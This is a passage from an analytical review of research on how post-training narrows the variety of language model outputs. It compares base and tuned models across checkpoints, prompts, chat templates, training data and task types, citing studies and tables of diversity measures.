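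Karouzos and colleagues attribute the pattern to tuned models expressing the same content in varied vocabulary. Repetition by the base model may also have contributed. Base models tend to repeat phrases within a text when sampled at a low temperature, and the wording score counts distinct phrases, so a story that repeats itself gets a low score even if the next story is entirely different. At the higher recommended temperature, the base model's wording score for stories rose from 0.23 to 0.36, but most of the gap remained. The pattern does not hold for every task. On GSM8K and a set of algebra problems, the wording became less varied too, while on geometry problems it became more varied.

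GPT-4.1 mini picked stories from the final Think and Instruct models, which were less varied, over the base model's about 97 percent of the time. Each pair it compared contained stories from different models, so its choices could not reflect how often a model repeated the same story.

### Removed errors and lost alternatives

A model's answers become less varied when it stops making mistakes, which is desirable. To separate this effect from other narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues used six tasks with checkable answers and measured variety both among all 16 answers and among only the correct ones. If training had removed only errors, variety among the correct answers would stay the same.

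The next table gives the average distances in meaning for the base model and the final Instruct model. The last column is the fall in distance among correct answers divided by the fall among all answers.

| Task | All answers | Correct answers | Share of the loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (instructions with checkable formats) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH, algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
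| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH, geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

Karouzos and colleagues report somewhat lower shares for IFEval (83 percent) and mathematics (57 to 64 percent). For MBPP they report 38 percent, which does not match their published distances. In the Instruct model, removed errors account for 38 percent, so the two shares may have been swapped.

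On five of the six tasks, most of the measured loss of diversity remains after excluding wrong answers. HumanEval is the exception, but its result is the least reliable because the base model solved very few of the problems, so its correct programs come from a small and presumably easy selection. A separate comparison of the programs' structure, which ignores variable names and comments, gives similar results for both programming tasks. Among correct HumanEval programs, the average structural distance was 0.59 for both the base and the Instruct model. Among correct MBPP programs, it fell from 0.93 for the base model to 0.69 for the Instruct model.

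The 91 percent for IFEval also needs careful interpretation, because an answer counts as correct if it obeys a rule that a program can check, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. A base model can obey the rule and still write something rambling or off the subject. Some of the apparent loss of good alternatives on IFEval may therefore be the removal of bad answers that passed the check.

### What the narrowing does to majority voting

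Repeated sampling helps only if the samples differ. On GSM8K, voting (taking the most common of 16 answers) raised the base model's score from 56 to 80 percent. The final Think model started at 93 percent and gained 0.4 points. It had little left to gain, so comparing models of equal accuracy is fairer. On the algebra problems, Karouzos and colleagues found that an RL-Zero model with a mathematics reward and the Think model without its reasoning both solved about 49 percent at the first attempt. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were about twice as varied, and voting raised its score by 15 points and the other model's by 7.

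The base model's extra variety did not make up for its lower accuracy, however. On GSM8K, even a vote over 16 of its answers scored well below a single answer from the Think model. The two tuned models were closer. On HumanEval, the Think model scored 88 percent with one attempt and the Instruct model 81 percent, but when one correct attempt out of 16 was enough, the Instruct model led by 98 percent to 96.

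Voting made most of the models, including the base model, slightly less accurate on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Presumably, the most common answer was often the misconception.

### Reinforcement learning without the earlier stages

The RL-Zero models provide the most direct evidence on whether training a model to follow instructions has to narrow its answers, and they do not appear to show mode collapse. They kept 93 percent of the base model's semantic diversity on average, and RL-Zero-IF, the variant rewarded for following instructions, kept 99 percent.

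The 99 percent is an average of very different results. On CRUXEval, where a model must work out what a short program will print, RL-Zero-IF's answers were twice as varied as the base model's. Without that task, the average is about 93 percent. On Alpaca, the task closest to ordinary requests to an assistant, RL-Zero-IF kept only 55 percent of the base model's variety, and the judge preferred its answers to the base model's just a third of the time. The variant trained with a general reward kept 49 percent on Alpaca and won 77 percent of comparisons, close to the Think model's 46 and 84 percent. So on this task, direct reinforcement learning with a general reward clearly improved the answers but also narrowed them about as much as the full sequence of stages did. The Vendi score fell much less than the distances on Alpaca, from 2.2 to about 2.0 in all three models, so the evidence of narrowing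 there is weaker than the distances suggest.

The RL-Zero models may have kept much of the base model's variety because training changed them little. They solved 50 to 61 percent of GSM8K problems at the first attempt, compared with 56 percent for the base model. The judge rated their stories about as good as the base model's. On IFEval, RL-Zero-IF improved from 45 to 60 percent, but the Think and Instruct models reached 79 and 82 percent.

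A later RL-Zero model, trained with a reward for working code, went from solving 2 percent of HumanEval problems at the first attempt to solving 67 percent. Its answers as a whole remained as varied as the base model's, with an average distance of 0.44, but nearly all of that variety was in the wrong answers. The average distance among its correct programs was only 0.07, slightly lower than in the Instruct model.

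Karouzos and colleagues also rank the rewards by how much variety they preserve, with instruction following first, mathematics second and code last at 88 percent. The ranking depends on very few training runs. On Alpaca, the first code model kept 56 percent of the variety and the later one, trained for more steps, kept 98 percent. Both models had a reward for code, so the kind of reward can't explain the difference.

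The developers used no KL penalty in these runs, which at first sight should have made the narrowing worse. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) ran controlled training that rewarded models for taking one side on questions of cultural values, such as individualism over collectivism. With a weaker KL penalty and the same number of steps, it became harder to get the models to argue the other side, even by asking them to.

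The reward probably explains the difference. Dierking and colleagues rewarded one of two equally reasonable answers over the other, and a weak KL penalty does the most damage in that situation. A check on a mathematics problem rewards every correct solution equally, so any mixture of correct solutions is optimal even without the penalty. The RL-Zero models were also far from optimal, since they still got around 40 percent or more of the GSM8K problems wrong. Sinha and colleagues described a feedback effect in which common answers gain faster than rare ones, but it would show up mainly as the errors disappear. The narrow set of correct programs on HumanEval is consistent with that effect, though it could also have come from the base model. Removing the KL penalty evidently doesn't cause collapse by itself, but these runs are no evidence that a stronger model trained the same way would keep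 93 percent.

### Covering the valid answers

A diversity score can be high even when many of the answers are useless, so Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, counted usable answers. They compared the base and tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B on the Spectrum Suite, a set of more than 90 tasks in which answers should vary, and on some extra tests. One test had 22 tasks with many valid answers that a program could check. They drew 100 answers at temperature 1 and counted the different valid ones.

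| The prompt contained | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the task | 5.8 | 11.7 |
| Three examples | 37.2 | 21.5 |
| Both | 44.2 | 20.7 |

When the prompt contained only a description, the tuned models produced twice as many usable answers as the base models, because fewer than a fifth of the base models' answers were valid. With three examples added, the base models produced more. Whether a user loses anything from tuning therefore depends on how they would otherwise have prompted the base model. People who write a one-line request get more usable answers, and more variety, from the tuned model.

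The count treats any difference in spelling as a different answer, so trivial variation could inflate it. Sorensen and colleagues therefore had people check whether the Gemma models' answers to 200 open-ended chat prompts were valid, and used a classifier to detect answers that were effectively duplicates. Given four example conversations, the base model again produced more distinct valid answers than the tuned one, although a smaller share of its answers were valid.

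They also measured how closely the models matched target distributions, including people's answers to opinion surveys, book preferences and draws from an urn. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and rises as they become more different, averaged 0.083 for the base models and 0.228 for the tuned ones. The paper describes the tuned models as worse on every task, but in one of its 21 comparisons, on the urn draws, the tuned Llama was closer to the target than its base model. The previous section's finding about coins and dice therefore extends to opinions, where people's real answers set the target.

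These scores use only the valid answers, with their probabilities rescaled to sum to 1. Before rescaling, the base models put about half their probability on valid answers, compared with more than 90 percent for the tuned models. A researcher simulating a survey with a base model would have to discard about half its output, but the remaining answers would be distributed more realistically than a tuned model's.

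A tuned model's narrow range of default answers would matter less if examples in the prompt could easily change it. Sorensen and colleagues tested this by giving each model several answers from the same source, often one person's survey responses or ratings, and having it predict the next. Tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On ordinary tests of knowledge and ability, where the examples only show what kind of answer to give, tuning raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. The tuned models could still learn the form of a task from examples, but they had more trouble using examples to override their default expectations about the answer. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that tuning gives models very strong prior beliefs, but they left the explanation to later work.

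### Stage, data and order

The Spectrum Suite comparisons treat all of post-training as one step. The Olmo 3 comparisons divide it into stages, but each stage changes several things at once. The Think line lost 62 percent at SFT, which combined a training method, a particular set of examples and the first large change to the model's weights since pretraining. The same method might have produced a different figure with a different dataset, as it did in the Instruct line's second round of SFT.

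The effect of training order is just as hard to separate. DPO removed 23 points in one line and 4 in the other, and the models it started from differed far more than the two sets of preference pairs. If DPO had come first, it might have removed most of the variety and made SFT appear to remove little. The similar endpoints of 38 and 34 percent could mean that the recipe has a natural floor, as Karouzos and colleagues propose, or only that the Instruct line inherited its limits from the Think checkpoint it started from. With one released model per stage, it is impossible to tell how much the results would vary if the same training were repeated.

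The results may also differ at other model sizes, since every checkpoint in the study had 7 billion parameters. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) also attributes the loss of semantic diversity to SFT on low-entropy data, and reports that the loss is worse in larger models.

In a side experiment, Sorensen and colleagues tested the effect of training data alone by fine-tuning the same three base models in the same way on two datasets of about 3,900 sequences each. One consisted of knowledge and ability tasks, which mostly have a single right answer, and the other came from the Spectrum Suite. Given only a description of a task, the models trained on the first dataset produced an average of 12.7 different valid answers in 100 attempts, and those trained on the second produced 21.8. Given only three examples, they produced 21.2 and 35.5. When the prompt contained both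 the description and the examples, the averages were nearly equal, at 39.5 and 40.8.

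## Experiments on whether training creates the narrowing or reveals it

The checkpoint comparisons show when a model's answers become alike, but not where its most common answers come from. A tuned model that keeps comparing time to a river may have picked up the habit from its instruction data. Or its base model may already have favoured the river in any text that clearly called for a metaphor, and post-training may only have taught it to treat a request as that kind of text. Researchers describe the first case as training creating the narrowing and the second as training revealing it. To tell the two apart, they change one thing, such as a few training examples or the opening words of a prompt, and keep the rest fixed.

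### Adding metaphors to the training data

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that post-training reveals and amplifies sameness but does not introduce it. They first tested two sizes each of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, drawing 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended questions from *Artificial Hivemind*. The average similarity between answers to the same question was already 0.71 to 0.81 after supervised fine-tuning, and rose to 0.81 to 0.84 after the last stage of post-training. The ranking of questions by how similar their answers were also changed little from one stage to the next (rank correlations of 0.87 and above).

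This is weak evidence that the sameness began before SFT, because the comparison left out the base models. The similarity scores are also hard to interpret. If different ideas score about 0.7 here, as they did for Schaeffer and colleagues, then the smaller Tülu model's answers were hardly repetitive after SFT, when they scored 0.71, and most of the narrowing came from DPO, which raised the score to 0.80.

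Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the base Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general instructions and answers from LIMA, a small published dataset, plus 30 requests for metaphors, each answered in the form "[topic] is a [image]". None of the 30 answers covered the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or used the images the researchers expected for them. The fine-tuned model still had a favourite image for four of the five topics, while its metaphors for hope were more varied. No metaphor in the fine-tuning data compared time to a river, so the model almost certainly learned that association in pretraining.

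Next they added one metaphor for each test topic and trained the model again. When the added metaphor used the topic's most common image, that image rose to between 48 and 92 percent of answers. When it used the sixth most common image, that image made up only 1 to 12 percent. When it compared the topic to food, the food never appeared, even though the test prompt repeated the training prompt word for word. For example, the model still wrote about rivers after training on a metaphor that began "Time is a sandwich made in the morning".

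These runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Fortier and colleagues repeated the main comparison while training all the weights. The table gives the favourite image's share of 100 answers per topic.

| Topic and favourite image | No test topics in the data | One example of the favourite added | One food example added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time: river | 57% | 90% | 39% |
| Nostalgia: photograph | 79% | 75% | 32% |
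| Doubt: shadow | 20% | 39% | 16% |
| Language: map | 31% | 59% | 18% |
| Hope: seed | 30% | 60% | 26% |

Again, the food images never appeared. But adding them reduced the favourite's share on every topic, and the photograph's share fell by more than half. A few odd examples apparently made the answers more varied without the model copying them. The smallest drops could easily be chance, and the favourite's average share in the LoRA runs fell only from 39 to 32 percent. Still, the result counts against Fortier and colleagues' suggestion that more diverse instruction data might not help much.

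Fortier and colleagues also found that the model learned the sandwich metaphor once the data contained five to seven copies of it, which is less than 1 percent of the examples. A single copy failed even though training went through the data 14 times. Pretraining therefore made the image hard to learn but not impossible. A favourite image could easily appear more than seven times in a commercial dataset. In the data for Olmo 3's Think version, for example, any image that its two teacher models overused would recur throughout. Fortier and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test changes across a whole dataset.

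### Prompting the base model like an assistant

Fortier and colleagues also tried to produce the same narrowing without any further training. When they had base models continue the opening "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", the images varied widely, from a rubber band to a worm. They then put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same words. Llama 3.1 8B compared time to a river in 87 percent of its answers, while Olmo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B compared it to a thief in 85 and 76 percent.

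The topic of time was an extreme case. Across the three models and five topics, the median share for the most common image was 34 percent, and Qwen3's most common image for nostalgia, a ghost, had only 16 percent. The contrast with the plain prompt is also less exact than it looks, because continuations of that prompt often did not follow the expected pattern, so the program that extracted the images could not always find them.

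The base model's answers could also be narrow or varied, depending on the examples in the prompt. After three familiar metaphors, Llama compared time to a river in 82 percent of answers and to a thief in 17 percent. After three less familiar ones, involving a library, a garden and a kettle, the river's share fell to 27 percent, and most of the remaining answers were spread over 26 other images. Sorensen and colleagues' counts of valid answers on other tasks showed that even a good prompt may not make a base model as narrow as a tuned one.

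If training only revealed a preference, the base and fine-tuned models should have the same favourites. Llama's favourites matched on time and doubt but not on the other topics:

| Topic | Base model after "Sure! Happy to help." | After fine-tuning with LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Time | river | river |
| Doubt | shadow | shadow |
| Nostalgia | time machine | photograph |
| Language | bridge | map |
| Hope | light | compass |

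Fortier and colleagues suggest that a base model has several sets of associations and that different prompts or training data bring out different ones. This is plausible, but it gives post-training a larger role than "revealing" implies, because the training determines which set a user sees.

Recent base models are also an imperfect record of what models were like before post-training, because their pretraining data probably include answers written by chatbots. Fortier and colleagues mention this as a possible reason why Qwen3 needed less prompting than the others to give uniform answers. If a base model has learned from many chatbot replies that begin with "Sure!", the narrow answers that follow this opening may come from the post-training of an older model. Testing a base model trained only on text from before ChatGPT would help to rule this out, but all three models in this experiment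 are more recent.

### The effect of the chat template

Chat products wrap each request in a template whose special markers show where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five tuned models the same instructions with and without their templates. Answers were more varied without the template in 41 of 45 comparisons. When the models completed five-sentence stories, for instance, removing the template raised the average distance in meaning between answers from 0.25 to 0.43. One model, asked for random news 1,024 times, wrote almost entirely about science with the template but also covered sport, health and politics without it.

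The weights were the same in both conditions, so a tuned model can evidently give more varied answers than it does in its usual format. The effect does not depend only on the exact markers. Replacing them with meaningless ones in the same layout made little difference, and plain "user" and "assistant" labels still gave less varied answers than the bare instruction.

Some of the additional variety probably came from poor answers, because a tuned model may not treat an instruction without the template as a request. Yun and colleagues tested this on a Llama 3.2 3B model they had fine-tuned with a template. Removing the template at test time reduced the model's score on school mathematics from 39 to 24 percent but raised its score on short programs from 16 to 30 percent. On general requests, the best of several answers consistently scored higher on a reward model when the template was used.

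Yun and colleagues avoided the mismatch by training another copy on the same instructions without any template and testing it without one too. This copy's answers had an average distance of 0.51 over six tasks, compared with 0.42 for the copy that used the template throughout. It also did better on school mathematics (44 percent) and on the reward model's comparisons, though slightly worse on programs. The template therefore seems to reduce variety without being necessary for good answers. But they did not measure the base model's variety, so it is unclear how much narrowing the instructions and answers caused on their own.

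The template's share of the effect also differs between models. In Jang and colleagues' sampling tests, the format explained part of the gap for Qwen2.5 but almost none of it for OLMo 2 after SFT.

### Narrowing within an answer

*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measures a model's branching factor, which is the effective number of tokens the model chooses from at each step, averaged over the answer. If H is the entropy of the complete answer and N is its length in tokens, the branching factor is exp(H/N). A branching factor of 2 over ten tokens gives as much choice as 2^10, or 1,024, equally likely answers. Yang and colleagues calculate it with top-p sampling at 0.9.

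Base models usually had a branching factor two to five times that of their tuned versions. The gap was widest at the start of an answer, where the factor could be as high as 12 for the base model and 1.2 for the tuned one. If those values held for five tokens, the base model would have about 249,000 effective openings and the tuned model between two and three.

Part of the narrowing occurs without tuning. The branching factor usually falls as an answer gets longer, in both base and tuned models, even when the prompt is a string of random tokens. When Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of an answer with random tokens, the factor jumped and then fell again. They conclude that a model's own earlier text narrows what it writes next. Tuning lowers the factor at the start of the answer and makes its early fall steeper.

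Researchers suspected that tuning mainly teaches a model to begin like an assistant, and that the base model already writes predictably after such a beginning. To test this, they had the base Llama 3 70B write answers, with a tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama supplying one word whenever the base model's most likely token had a low probability. Most of these words came near the start, and the base model's branching factor then dropped quickly. It dropped more slowly on multiple-choice knowledge questions.

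Some of that drop may come from the method, since the tuned model supplied words exactly where the base model was least certain. Those words came from a post-trained model, so post-training may also have determined which path the answer took. The phrase "Sure! Happy to help." is a cleaner test because it is always the same and unrelated to the topic. Fortier and colleagues also looked at the images in the answers, whereas the branching factor doesn't measure meaning. The two experiments have different weaknesses, but both suggest that a few words in an assistant's style can make a base model much more predictable.

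Yang and colleagues' stage comparisons also show that SFT does not always cause most of the narrowing. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, SFT reduced the branching factor on stories by 42 percent and DPO reduced it by 21 percent. For the 13-billion-parameter version, SFT reduced it by 15 percent and DPO by 26 percent. In another developer's pipeline, SFT reduced the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or reinforcement learning then reduced it to about 2.17.

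### Do instructions themselves narrow the answer?

Yang and colleagues added detail to prompts to test whether instructions account for much of the narrowing, since a precise request rules out many answers. The results were inconsistent. Providing more of a news article's opening text made the model's continuation more predictable, but when the model had to avoid certain words, a longer list of banned words raised the branching factor. Yang and colleagues suggest that negative instructions may be harder for models to process.

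The template experiments are also hard to explain by the content of the request, because the same instruction produced more varied answers once Yun and colleagues removed the markers around it. "Sure! Happy to help." strongly affected base models without adding any requirement. The narrowing in these cases seems to depend more on cues about what kind of text should follow. An assistant's voice is one such cue, but three well-worn metaphors had nearly as strong an effect with no assistant or instruction. Unusual metaphors had the opposite effect, although the task was the same.

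A chat product adds its template to every request, so in ordinary use the instruction and the cue always come together. A user who gets similar answers may therefore blame the wording of the request, when the answers would be similar with any wording.

### Training a model toward one side

Dierking and colleagues trained models on cultural values much more intensively than the metaphor experiments, which added only a few examples. They used about 2,950 questions, each describing an everyday decision with two reasonable answers that express opposite values. One asks whether to defend your view against a team leader or defer to the leader's experience. The questions cover six pairs of opposing values. For each pair, they trained one copy of a model to choose one side and another copy to choose the other. They kept about half of the questions for testing, including every question about work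 or family.

The table shows averages over the 12 copies of Llama 3.1 trained with SFT. A question counts as "followed" only if the model picks the requested answer for both sides, and as "recognised" only if it correctly identifies which answer expresses each side.

| Unseen questions | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained side chosen by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
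| Instructions for both sides followed | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Both sides recognised | 76% | 11% | 94% |

After one-sided training, the models chose the trained side almost every time, even when the prompt told them to favor the other. The results were nearly the same for work and family, topics that never appeared in training, so the models had generalized beyond the answers they were trained on.

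Copies of the same starting model ended up with opposite defaults, so pretraining cannot have determined which side they favoured. This is strong evidence that training can create a default. Dierking and colleagues also trained reward models on preferences that favoured one side only 75 percent of the time. Under the strongest reward pressure, the resulting language models chose that side by default on 93 percent of questions. When the preferences were split 55 to 45, they chose the favoured side on 70 percent. The formula for reward training with a weak KL penalty predicts this kind of exaggeration.

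Models kept much more of their ability to argue the other side when they answered in their own words than when they chose between two answers. A judge model scored the written answers from 1 to 7, where 7 meant full support for the requested side and 4 meant balance. When Dierking and colleagues told the Llama models to take the side opposed by training, the average score fell from 6.3 before training to 5.1 after it. Models that almost never chose the opposing answer from a pair could still write in its favour. The training had used only multiple-choice questions, which may explain why it reduced the ability more in that format. GPT-4.1 mini's free-text answers for the opposing side stayed strong until late in training.

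Dierking and colleagues then tested whether the models could no longer match an answer to a value, or could match it but did not choose it. On most questions where a model failed to follow the instruction, it also failed to recognise the right answer. After the one-sided training, they trained the models further on only recognition questions, covering both sides. The models could then follow instructions for either side again, and mostly kept their trained default (last column of the table). This recovery took few updates, which suggests that the one-sided training had blocked access to the other view more than it had erased it.

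That conclusion needs some caution. The recognition questions and the test instructions had similar wording, and Dierking and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement may partly be transfer from one task to the other. The recovery was also uneven across the 12 models. One kept its trained default on only 35 percent of questions, and another gave valid free-text answers only 21 percent of the time. In a repeat using political questions from Pew surveys, recognition rose from 13 to 33 percent during one-sided training, while the ability to follow both sides fell from 46 to 31 percent. Failure to recognise the other side therefore can't explain every loss.

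Each setting also had only one training run. The test compared the probabilities of the answer letters A and B, and after SFT, three of the 12 Llama models put almost no probability on either letter, which makes their scores unreliable. But the loss was just as severe in the six models that still put at least 80 percent of their probability on A and B.

A model can have a strong default and still be able to follow both sides of a question. Dierking and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini with DPO at several penalty weights, and the trained side became the default on nearly all questions at every weight. At a weight of 2, the model could still follow both sides on more than 80 percent of questions, but at 0.05 it could do so on fewer than 25 percent. The pattern was less consistent with RLHF, where the models trained under the weakest reward pressure were the hardest to steer in free-text answers.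 Dierking and colleagues also propose stance-distribution matching, a way to control the default itself.

### How far "revealed" goes

Fortier and colleagues could not use one example to teach a model to compare time to a sandwich, but Dierking and colleagues reversed a model's default on questions about values. The results are compatible because Dierking and colleagues used more than 200 questions for each pair of values, all pushing the model toward the same value. They also put both answers in the prompt, so neither was improbable to begin with.

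Made-up figures illustrate how much the starting probability matters. Suppose each copy of a training example multiplies the odds of its image by 20. An image that starts at 30 percent rises to about 90 percent after one copy. An image that starts at one in 100,000 rises only to about one in 5,000, so it would probably not appear in 100 samples. After five copies, it reaches 97 percent. Real training does not multiply odds by a fixed factor, but the pattern is close to what Fortier and colleagues observed: common images rose after one example, while the sandwich took five to seven.

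On this reading, a count of zero does not show that the model learned nothing from the food examples. Fortier and colleagues drew 100 answers per topic with top-p sampling at 0.9, which discards the least likely tokens, so a food image could have become a hundred times more likely without appearing. Comparing the probability of "sandwich" before and after training would show whether the model did not learn the image or learned it too slowly for it to appear in the samples.

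"Revealed" is also too broad if it covers anything to which the base model gives some probability, because a base model gives some probability to almost any text. A more useful test is whether the base model already has the same preference under a reasonable prompt. It does for rivers and shadows, but for several other images the favourite changes. Training also seems to have created the avoidance of round numbers, which Ansari found only in tuned models. A different prompt might still bring out that habit in a base model, as the assistant's opening did for metaphors, but nobody has shown this.

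All these experiments are limited because researchers did not control the pretraining data. *Echo Chamber* (2025) avoids this problem by pretraining small models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on known mixtures of mathematical text and question-and-answer datasets. In these models, reinforcement learning caused the narrowing by making one pattern learned in pretraining dominant and suppressing the others.

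## When the lost variety matters and when it does not

A narrower range of answers harms a user only if the missing answers were worth having. Defenders of post-training argue that most of them were wrong or incoherent, or that a tuned model still gives their content in another form. Their best evidence comes from programming and from questions about facts and opinions. The harm is clearer when a group of people wants many different ideas, and when a program can check many attempts at a hard problem.

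### Counting only usable answers

*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) counts only the distinct answers that pass a quality test, as Sorensen and colleagues do. Its measure, effective semantic diversity, is the number of different acceptable answers divided by the total number of answers drawn.

Suppose two models each write ten metaphors about time. The base model writes four usable ones (two rivers, a thief and a candle) and six pieces of nonsense. The tuned model writes ten usable ones (seven rivers, a thief, a weaver and a candle). The tuned model produces four distinct usable metaphors in ten attempts and the base model three, although the tuned model repeats itself more. Two of its usable metaphors, picked at random, differ 53 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for the base model.

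Shypula and colleagues worked mainly with programs, because a computer can check what they do. Each of their 108 prompts described an input, such as a list of groups of four numbers, and asked for any function that processes it. A program passed if it ran without errors and returned a result for every test input. Two programs counted as the same if their results matched on every input. The researchers drew 32 programs per prompt from the base versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 and from versions tuned with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning.

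Effective diversity was highest for the preference-tuned models, followed by the SFT models and then the base models. For DPO alone, the advantage over SFT on programs could have been due to chance. The ranking was the same for 100 story prompts, where GPT-4.1 mini judged the stories' quality and similarity. But when Shypula and colleagues looked only at working programs, those from the preference-tuned models were less varied than those from the SFT models. The preference-tuned models still had higher effective diversity overall because more of their programs worked.

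The quality test for programs was so easy that a function that only counts its inputs would pass. One version of the measure compares programs in pairs, and its published formula counts a working program and a broken one as different. This raises the score of a model whose programs fail about half the time.

The ranking can also depend on the number of draws. In the metaphor example, a thousand draws would give the base model about 400 usable answers, enough to include rare images, while the tuned model might still produce only a few different ones. Sorensen and colleagues drew 100 answers per task, and their base models gave more distinct valid answers than the tuned ones once the prompt contained three examples. Some of the prompts that asked for programs also contained examples, so prompting doesn't fully explain the disagreement. A working program is probably harder for a base model to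 produce than a short valid answer.

Removing errors explains only part of the narrowing. In the Olmo 3 comparisons, Karouzos and colleagues found that on five of six checkable tasks, most of the loss in variety remained when they counted only correct answers.

### One answer with the content of several

A model that repeats an answer may also be giving a variety of views within it. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) describes three ways for a model to represent different views. Under steerable pluralism, the model faithfully takes on a particular perspective when someone steers it there. Under distributional pluralism, the model gives different answers in the same proportions as some population does. Under Overton pluralism, a single answer can include the whole range of reasonable views.

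A base model asked five times whether schools should set homework might say yes twice, say no twice, and once continue with a list of other questions about schools. A tuned model might give five nearly identical answers, each with the case for and against homework. By any comparison between answers, the tuned model would be less varied. But someone who reads only one answer would learn more from the tuned model.

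Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, found this pattern when they compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with its chat version. They drew five answers to each of 434 contested yes-or-no questions. The average vocabulary overlap between answers to the same question rose from 0.17 for the base model to 0.36 for the chat model, while average length rose from 37 to 412 words. The base model mostly answered yes or no, while the chat model mostly presented both sides and changed its position less from one answer to the next.

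Lake and colleagues then checked what the chat model left out, using 50 open-ended questions such as how to manage time better. GPT-4 rated how much of each base answer the chat answer covered, and how helpful the base answer was. When the chat answer left out much of a base answer, that base answer tended to be unhelpful. They conclude that quality control and the merging of information explain most of the apparent loss of diversity.

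This is a good defence of tuned models as sources of information and advice, but it relies on a small model from 2023 and on GPT-4's ratings of helpfulness. A judge that favours long, balanced answers would give a short, one-sided answer a low rating even if it contained something useful. Five answers per question from the base model would also usually miss a good idea that appears once in a hundred answers.

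Ordinary preference training does not guarantee balanced answers either. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* suggests that RLHF may produce balanced answers only to the extent that users prefer them. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), a model trained to include many perspectives covered more of the views in human reference answers than the same model did when prompted to include many perspectives.

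Merging different answers into one works for arguments because a reader can use several at once. It doesn't work for a story, which can have only a few plots, or for a request for one name. It is also unhelpful in survey simulation, where each answer should represent one respondent.

### How much variety a task needs

Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, sort requests into eight types and define what counts as a useful difference between answers to each type.

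| Type of task | Example | Useful difference |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | What is the largest Spanish-speaking country? | None |
| Several correct answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country | Another correct answer |
| Random choice | Roll an imaginary die | Another outcome |
| Problem with a checkable solution | How many divisors does 196 have? | Another method |
| Open problem or design | Design a comfortable room that uses little energy | Another strategy |
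| History and society | Why is Isaac Newton famous? | Another factual perspective |
| Creative writing | Tell me a riddle | Another plot, genre, tone or similar element |
| Advice or opinion | What is a good Mother's Day gift? | Another view |

In a check of these definitions, 22 people judged 105 pairs of answers from every type except checkable problems. Half saw the definition for the task, and the other half decided for themselves whether a user would find the answers meaningfully different. The two groups' majority verdicts correlated at 0.90. Embedding distances correlated with the second group's verdicts at 0.78, while judge models given the definitions correlated with them at 0.90 to 0.94. The sample is small, at 15 pairs per type, but it suggests that embeddings miss some differences that matter to people.

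The choice of measure also affects whether variety appears to reduce quality. When Jain and colleagues measured variety by counting different words and scored quality with a general reward model, GPT-4o's more varied answers looked much worse. When they used the table's definitions of variety and a separate quality checklist for each prompt, almost no loss of quality remained, though the loss was more noticeable in open models. They also found, in preliminary tests, that post-training doesn't necessarily collapse variety as the table defines it.

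More variety can be harmful in the cases marked "None" in the table. When given general prompts for diverse answers, models gave an average of about two different answers in five attempts at a question with one correct answer, so at least one of the two must have been wrong.

Even on a task with many good answers, a model can vary more than people do. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han compared four small tuned models with human data. They divided the average similarity among a model's answers by that among people's answers, so a ratio above 1 means the model is more uniform than people. On programming problems, the median ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, with the two Gemma models more uniform than the human programmers and the two Qwen models more varied. On opinion surveys, three of the four models were clearly more uniform than people,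 including Qwen3.5 4B, which had been more varied than people on the programming problems.

Some of the Qwen models' extra variety may have come from mistakes, because their programs only had to be readable as Python, while the human programs had all passed the tests. Still, the results suggest that being too uniform is not a fixed property of a tuned model. Skobelev, Fithian and Han could correct both too much and too little variety with further fine-tuning on human answers.

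### Open-ended requests

Estimates of how often users ask questions with many good answers differ widely. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 37,426 short English requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and it labeled about 70 percent as open-ended. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) also used GPT-4o to search WildChat, but it describes the vast majority of the requests there as unsuitable because they don't allow several valid answers. It excluded requests for code and for rewriting a text, which may explain part of the gap.

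NoveltyBench consists of 1,000 of these real requests and 100 that the researchers wrote. They drew ten answers to each request from each of 20 tuned models at temperature 1. A classifier grouped answers if a user who had seen one would gain little from another. It agreed with human labels on roughly three quarters of test pairs, so the counts of distinct answers are approximate.

They also calculated a utility score that combines variety with quality. They assumed a user has an 80 percent chance of asking for another answer after each one, and they gave no credit for repeats. A model that gave the same perfect answer ten times would score about 2.2 out of 10.

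| Model | Distinct answers out of 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.7 | 2.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.7 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.2 | 3.4 |
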